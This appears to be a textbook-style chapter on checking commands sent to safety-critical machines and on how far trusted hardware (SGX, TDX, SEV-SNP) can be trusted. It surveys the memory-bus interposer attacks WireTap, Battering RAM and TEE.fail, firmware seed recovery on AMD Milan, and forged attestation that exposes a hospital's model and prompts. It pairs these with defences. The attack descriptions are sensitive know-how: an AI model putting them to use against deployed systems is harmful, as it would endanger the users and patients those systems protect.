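Hasan and Mohan argue that a machine's inertia often keeps it safe during the delay, since a drone does not reach the ground the moment its propellers stop. But a drone in free fall drops 0.8 metres in 0.4 seconds and 12.5 metres in 1.6 seconds. The argument is even weaker for the syringe pump, because the pump cannot withdraw a drug that has entered a patient's blood.

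### The chance of catching a false command

As with random audits of a model's answers, checking each command independently with probability p catches at least one of m false commands with probability

1 − (1 − p)^m.

If each false command has a p = 0.2 chance of being caught, the chance of catching at least one in m = 10 is 1 − 0.8^10, or about 0.89. But the chance of stopping the first false command is only 0.2. If the attack continues until a check catches it, an average of four false commands reach the actuator first.

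Under the same formula, SCATE's reported average of three runs to catch the robot arm's false command, and its 99th percentile of 12, both fit a command that was checked in only about a third of runs. If SCATE had checked the command in half of the runs, it would have caught 99% of attacks within seven runs. A designer should therefore look up the checking rate for each dangerous command instead of relying on the overall share.

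Hasan and Mohan tested SCATE on attacks that its rules could recognise, and they assume that the rules never make mistakes. The prototype chose which commands to check using a standard C random number generator. An attacker who can predict the generator's output could avoid detection by falsifying only the commands that SCATE will skip, although Hasan and Mohan note that a hardware generator could replace it.

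Random checks are needed largely because each switch takes 66 ms. VanNostrand and colleagues measured 75.1 microseconds per switch on the same model of Raspberry Pi, so most of the 66 ms is probably software set-up. Hasan and Mohan attribute the delay to the chain of calls through Linux and the secure operating system, and report 2 ms for a microcontroller design that they ran on Arm's simulation software. For future work, they suggest collecting several commands and checking them in one switch. For the rover, one 66 ms switch for all four commands would fit easily into 200 ms. Every command would then be checked, although the first would have to wait for the fourth.

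### When a check fails or arrives late

A late check may still pass, while a failed check means that noise, a fault or an attacker has changed something. In both cases the controller must act at the deadline, even if it only keeps the motor at its current setting.

| Response | Suitable when | How an attacker could exploit it |
|---|---|---|
| Withhold the action | The action is irreversible and waiting does little harm | Make checks fail so that the machine stops working |
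| Use the last valid result | Conditions change slowly and few results are missing | Block new images while the road ahead changes |
| Switch to a simpler controller | The machine must keep moving or stop safely | Force it to run slowly or in a cruder mode |
| Act and review later | The action is reversible or the possible loss is small | Cause damage before the review |

*Protecting Actuators in Safety-Critical IoT Systems from Control Spoofing Attacks* (Hasan, 2019) describes Contego-TEE, an earlier design by Hasan and Mohan that includes versions of the first three. It can ignore a bad command, which leaves the actuator on its last valid setting, or replace the command with a safe one chosen in advance. It also limits how many commands a task may send in each period, so malware cannot damage a motor with a burst of them. Its structure follows Simplex, an older approach in which a simple,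 verified controller takes over when the complex one puts the machine in danger.

For an irreversible action, the designer has to compare the harm of acting wrongly with the harm of not acting. A syringe pump can usually withhold a dose for a few seconds while it repeats the check. But failing to brake in an emergency can cause a collision, which is also irreversible. If the camera check fails, the car could switch to a simple controller that uses radar to slow the car. An airbag leaves even less time for checks. Hasan and Mohan give 60 ms for detecting a crash and inflating the bag, so a local crash sensor with its own short trigger program is safer than a long chain of checks.

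A system can act before the check finishes if the action is reversible. For example, a car can show a lane warning immediately and remove it if the check fails. A bank can approve a small card payment and refund it later, but it should hold a large transfer until the check finishes because it may never recover the money.

The last valid result needs an age limit. At 30 frames a second, a car travelling at 100 km/h moves another 0.9 metres on old information for each missing frame. A limit of three frames would allow 2.8 metres before the simpler controller takes over. Without a limit, an attacker could get the same effect as a replay attack, without needing a key, by blocking the link just after the camera has seen an empty road.

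A car that stops on every alarm is also easy to attack. Forging a tag is practically impossible, but an attacker can easily change one bit to make a tag fail, and a sudden stop on a motorway can be as dangerous as a false command. Noise could also stop such a car. If a link corrupts one bit in 10^12 and carries 30 frames a second, each of 24.9 million bits, a frame fails about once every 22 minutes.

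MIPI's extension includes an ordinary error-detecting code as well as the MAC, which can help distinguish noise from tampering. If both checks fail, noise is likely, but if only the MAC check fails, somebody may have changed the data and corrected the code to match. An attacker can leave the code wrong to imitate noise, so the controller should count all failures. It could skip a single bad frame, switch to the simpler controller after three in a row, and return to normal only after a long series of valid frames. The simpler controller needs a separate sensor and cable, or the same attacker can block the input to both controllers.

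## Judging how far the trusted hardware can be trusted

A key broker accepts an attestation report on the assumption that only a genuine, protected chip could have signed it. In 2025, researchers extracted the keys that sign these reports from server processors, using equipment that cost less than $1,000. The attacks worked partly because Intel had given up some physical protection years earlier to make its TEE larger and faster.

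### Why servers gave up the integrity tree

The first version of SGX kept an integrity tree over its protected memory and changed a version number at every write. *Supporting Intel® SGX on Multi-Package Platforms* (Johnson, Makaram and colleagues, 2025; first published by Intel in 2021) explains why this did not suit servers. Each extra level of the tree multiplies the memory it can cover by eight. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues) reports that Intel wanted to increase the protected memory from 512 MB to 1 TB. This 2,048-fold increase would require four more levels, so a read that missed every cache could need four more memory accesses. At the 23.4% overhead calculated earlier, MACs and version numbers for 1 TB would also need about 240 GB of extra storage.

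Intel therefore left the tree out of its server version. Johnson and colleagues write that only a small encryption delay remains on each memory access, but they give no measured figure for the gain. The earlier figures of about 22% for an SGX-style tree in the SeDA simulations and 5 to 6% for language models in server SGX give only a rough idea, because the hardware and programs differ too much to subtract one from the other. The benefit of the larger memory is clearer, because a model that fits in it avoids constantly moving data, which greatly slowed VGG-16 in a small enclave.

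Server SGX relies on access control inside the processor to keep other software out. It also uses one of the memory's ECC bits to mark protected data, and trusted firmware checks at start-up that no two protected addresses map to the same memory location. These measures stop the host's software from changing or replaying protected data, but they don't stop a person with equipment on the memory bus from doing so.

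With TDX, Intel added an optional integrity mode that, according to *TME-Box* (2024), stores a MAC for every 64 bytes. The MAC detects altered data, but it has no version number, so it cannot detect replay. AMD's SEV-SNP, the technology behind its confidential virtual machines, uses a table that records the owner of each memory page. Shen and Qin explain in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) that this table stops the hypervisor from remapping or replaying pages. The table controls which software can access a page, but it does not authenticate the data that the memory chips return.

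| | Early SGX | Server SGX | TDX | SEV-SNP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protected memory | Up to 512 MB | Up to 1 TB | Whole virtual machines | Whole virtual machines |
| Main defence against the host's software | Access control and integrity tree | Access control and address checks | Access control, with optional MACs | Page-ownership table |
| Detects physical changes to memory | Yes | Only with the newer integrity mode | Only with integrity mode | No |
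| Detects physical replay | Yes | No | No | No |
| Same data written twice to one address | Encrypts differently | Encrypts identically | Encrypts identically | Encrypts identically |

The last row matters most for the 2025 attacks. Someone who watches the memory of a current server TEE can recognise a repeated value without decrypting it, and can sometimes work out a secret from the repetitions.

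### WireTap, Battering RAM and TEE.fail

All three attacks use an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between a memory module and its slot. WireTap and TEE.fail only observe the traffic, while Battering RAM redirects it.

| | WireTap | Battering RAM | TEE.fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made public | September 2025 | September 2025 | October 2025 |
| Equipment | Under $1,000 | About $50 | Under $1,000 |
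| Memory | DDR4 | DDR4 | DDR5 |
| Targets | SGX | SGX and SEV-SNP | SGX, TDX and SEV-SNP |
| Result | SGX attestation key | Access to SGX memory; broken SEV-SNP attestation | Intel certification key; signing keys from a program in an AMD confidential virtual machine |

The WireTap cost comes from SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security*, and SecurityWeek also gives the $50 cost of Battering RAM. Chuang and colleagues write that earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000. That work, *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus* by Lee, Jung and colleagues, showed that the addresses on the bus are unencrypted and reveal which parts of memory a program uses.

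Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, points out that the attacker needs physical access and, for TEE.fail, control of the operating system's kernel. A dishonest server operator has both. The reported attack times differ, but any of them would fit into a maintenance visit. Schneier's post gives three minutes for TEE.fail, while *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a forum post by an employee of the blockchain company Ritual, gives about 15 minutes for TEE.fail and under 45 minutes for WireTap.

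On a fully updated Intel machine that Intel's checks gave the highest trust status, TEE.fail recovered the key that certifies the processor's attestation keys. On AMD's newest processors, it instead recovered keys from OpenSSL, a common cryptography library, running inside a confidential virtual machine. AMD had added a feature that hides encrypted memory from the hypervisor, but the feature does not hide traffic on the memory bus.

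### A GPU workload that passed attestation unprotected

With the Intel key, Chuang and colleagues could sign a report for any program on an unprotected machine. They also showed that they could present another computer's NVIDIA attestation as their own without extracting a key from the GPU. In their tests, a program for running notebooks and a language-model service both passed NVIDIA's confidential-computing attestation while the workloads ran outside any TEE.

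This defeats the hospital's key-release sequence. The forged processor report can contain the broker's random number, all the approved hashes and the attacker's public key. The GPU report is genuine but describes someone else's GPU. Both reports pass the broker's checks, so the broker encrypts the model's key for the attacker, who can then read the prompts, replace the weights and change the answers. Every reply still has a valid MAC, because the hospital's encrypted connection now ends in the attacker's program.

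### "Out of scope" in four places

Intel responded to the WireTap and Battering RAM attacks by saying that its server memory encryption was never meant to stop such attacks and that it would not issue a CVE, the standard public identifier for a vulnerability. To protect against attacks that redirect memory, it recommends the integrity mode, available on 5th-generation Xeon and some Xeon 6 processors. Intel takes the same position on DDR5 in *TEE.fail* (2025). In *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), AMD also calls physical attacks out of scope and plans no mitigations. Schneier objects that secure enclaves are supposed to withstand physical access. Whether the manufacturers' response is adequate depends on where the machine is.

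Trusting the hardware is mostly reasonable in a locked data centre that the user owns, though the owner still has to trust the technicians. An attacker has to get past guards and cameras, fit a device and come back for the results. KU Leuven (2025), where some of the Battering RAM researchers work, warns that maintenance staff or a government could carry out that attack without leaving a trace. The Ritual employee thinks such an operation would be hard to keep quiet because several people would know about it. Both can be right, since a device that leaves nothing in the server's logs may still appear on camera.

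A rented server is harder to judge because the customer cannot see where it is. A large cloud company's guards protect the hospital against outsiders and hinder a single dishonest employee, but the company itself controls the building. The *Physical integrity* post argues that, with a smaller provider, a TDX report from a real data centre looks the same as one from an attacker's garage. The manufacturers' reply is acceptable here only if the customer has separate evidence of who holds the machine.

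A roadside cabinet may stand unwatched all night, so an attacker has far more than 15 minutes. A server TEE there protects against malicious software but should not be relied on to stop someone who opens the cabinet. The designer needs memory protection with MACs and version numbers, or a model small enough to stay on the chip. Each cabinet should also have its own keys, so that opening one does not expose the rest.

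A customer's device is the worst case because the attacker may own it and can work on it for months. *Hello Again* (2026) found weaknesses in how Intel and AMD each use counters in separate flash chips to stop someone from restoring old data on laptops. The AMD weakness allows attacks even if the flash chip has no flaw. Keeping the counter inside the processor is safer. A carmaker that stores its minimum software version in a separate chip should check for the same problem, or an owner might be able to bring back a detector with a known bug.

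### Attacks that need only software

Guards and locks do not stop an attack that a host's administrator can run in software. Shen and Qin demonstrated such an attack on AMD's EPYC Milan, the first generation of processors with SEV-SNP.

AMD ties each attestation key to a firmware version. In simplified form, the chip starts from a secret root seed and hashes it 255 − v times to get the seed for version v:

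seed for version v = H(H(… H(root seed) …)), with 255 − v hashes

Firmware version 10 gets its seed by hashing the root seed 245 times. It can hash that seed once more to get version 9's, but it cannot reverse a hash to get version 11's, so an attacker who breaks old firmware should still be unable to sign as new firmware. Shen and Qin recovered the root seed, which gives the seeds for every version. They could then forge reports for any firmware version, so requiring the latest update does not protect a verifier from this attack. An update may block the method used to extract the seed, but an attacker who already has the seed can still use it. Shen and Qin demonstrated the attack only on Milan, so their result does not show that later generations have the same flaw.

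The *Physical integrity* post describes another weakness, BadAML. The host gives each virtual machine tables that describe its hardware and contain small programs for the virtual machine's operating system to run. A program in a malicious table can read and change private memory. Attestation still succeeds if the launch hashes don't cover the tables. TDX can measure them with the right configuration, and hashing a few tables at start-up adds no time to each inference.

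The host also controls interrupts and shares caches with the protected program, so it can learn about the program from timing. *Proof of Cloud* (2025), a proposal for proving that a server is in a real data centre, cites attacks in which the host steps through a TDX virtual machine a little at a time, monitors its cache use or sends it malicious interrupts. Timing attacks usually leak secrets rather than change data, but an attacker who obtains a MAC key can also change data undetected.

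Programmers can write code whose running time and memory accesses do not depend on secrets. This does not always protect the secrets, since TEE.fail broke OpenSSL code of this kind on AMD processors. Programmers can also hold every answer until a fixed time. In the earlier vision system, frames usually take 14 ms before protection, and one in 1,000 takes 17 ms. Holding all of them until 17 ms adds 3 ms to the usual frame but nothing to the slow ones, which the deadline must allow for anyway. The same method can slow a chatbot more. If it normally produces a token every 5 ms and the server holds each one until 15 ms, the reply takes three times as long.

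### When the host stops serving

No cloud TEE can force a hostile host to keep serving requests. The host can shut the virtual machine down or slow it just enough to miss deadlines, and the slowdown is harder to detect because it can look like heavy traffic. Designs such as RT-TEE can keep urgent tasks running when a device's operating system is compromised, but not if someone removes the battery.

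When server SGX reads protected data and finds that ordinary software has overwritten it, the processor treats this as an attack and disables SGX. Johnson and colleagues placed this check after ECC correction so that a correctable memory error would not trigger it. Disabling SGX this way favours integrity over availability, which suits the hospital better than a brake controller.

The client therefore needs its own time limit and a second provider to send the request to. If a reply must start within 1.5 seconds, the hospital could wait 0.5 seconds and then try the second provider, which would have one second to start replying. The second provider's server must already have loaded the model and passed attestation. Using a second provider also adds another place where prompts could leak.

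### Proving who holds the machine

A verifier can defend against many forged reports by checking whose chip signed them. *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) proposes that the organisation running a server sign a certificate for the processor's unique identifier. The client verifies the ordinary attestation report, then compares the identifier in it with the one in the certificate. An attacker who has stolen a key from another Intel processor cannot pass this check, because Intel's certificate ties the key to the chip it came from.

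The comparison added about 5.2 ms to attestation on TDX, or 36%. On SGX with a remote verification service it added 5.5 ms, but this was only 4.5% of the time because the network delay made the whole exchange longer. Either delay is small if it occurs once per connection. *Proof of Cloud* instead uses a TPM, a separate security chip, or a virtual version of one. Sakurai quotes about 550 ms for a signed statement from the physical chip and 300 ms for one from the virtual version. If a user's first request had to wait for the virtual version, the wait would use a fifth of a 1.5-second limit. Sakurai works for a company with a confidential-computing laboratory and has an interest in how the methods compare, but the difference is too large to depend on small details of the tests.

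AMD and Intel have related methods. AMD can give a registered cloud provider its own attestation key, but Shen and Qin note that delivering this key depends on the chip's original key, so it may not restore trust in a Milan processor. Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsement lets an owner sign for particular machines. The *Physical integrity* post said the tools for this were not yet available, but Sakurai wrote in September 2026 that Intel ships them with its attestation software. A buyer should check whether a provider uses the tools. According to the *Physical integrity* post, Microsoft's Azure and Amazon's AWS already sign a statement that a protected machine is theirs, while Google did so for its managed container service but not for ordinary confidential virtual machines.

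Ownership checks only move the trust to the owner. The owner's technician can still attach an interposer, and an administrator can still run the Milan attack on a machine with a valid certificate.

### A procedure for judging a system

1. State who can touch the machine, and for how long without a witness. The list should include cleaners, repair staff and anyone who handled the server before delivery. If a person whom the designer does not trust can spend 15 minutes alone with it, the TEE counts only as protection against software.

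2. List the TCB and write next to each part which evidence covers it. For the hospital, the list includes the processor, the GPU, their firmware, the virtual machine's operating system, the serving program, the host's hardware tables and the attestation service. A part without evidence, such as the switch-control program in Yin and Wang's tests, means trusting whoever runs it.

3. Restrict which machines may attest. If the broker accepts only the 40 processors that the hospital rents, a key from any other chip is useless. The broker can also refuse Milan processors and require Intel's integrity mode. New servers must be on the list before traffic rises, or autoscaling will start machines that cannot obtain the model.

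4. Tie each machine to an owner or a place. The processor's identifier suits this better than its attestation key, which changes with every security update. Where no provider will sign, people can inspect the machines, as an alliance also named Proof of Cloud does, but that is slow for a large fleet.

5. Plan how to revoke keys and how long a patch will take. If the owner needs an hour to revoke a machine, verifiers fetch the new list every six hours and connections last up to an hour, a stolen key can remain useful for eight hours after its discovery. The owner cannot call back weights that the attacker has already copied. Patching also affects latency. If servers are 80% busy and a tenth of them restart at once, the others become 89% busy, and in the earlier queueing model the average response takes 80% longer. No patch will remove the weakness behind TEE.fail, because Intel has indicated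 that microcode, the updatable code inside its processors, cannot change the memory encryption. For that weakness the plan has to name a safer location or replacement hardware.

6. Decide which independent check remains if the TEE fails. Two operators can run the same model, and a difference between their answers reveals a fault as long as one of them is honest and the client allows for rounding. Using processors from different manufacturers avoids a shared flaw. If each server is late for 1% of requests and the delays are independent, waiting for both makes 1 − 0.99², or about 2%, late. The hospital would also expose its prompts to two operators, so it may prefer to repeat a random sample of requests on a machine of its own. The car cannot wait for a second opinion from elsewhere, so it depends on the simple radar controller described earlier, which should not share the detector's processor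 or keys.
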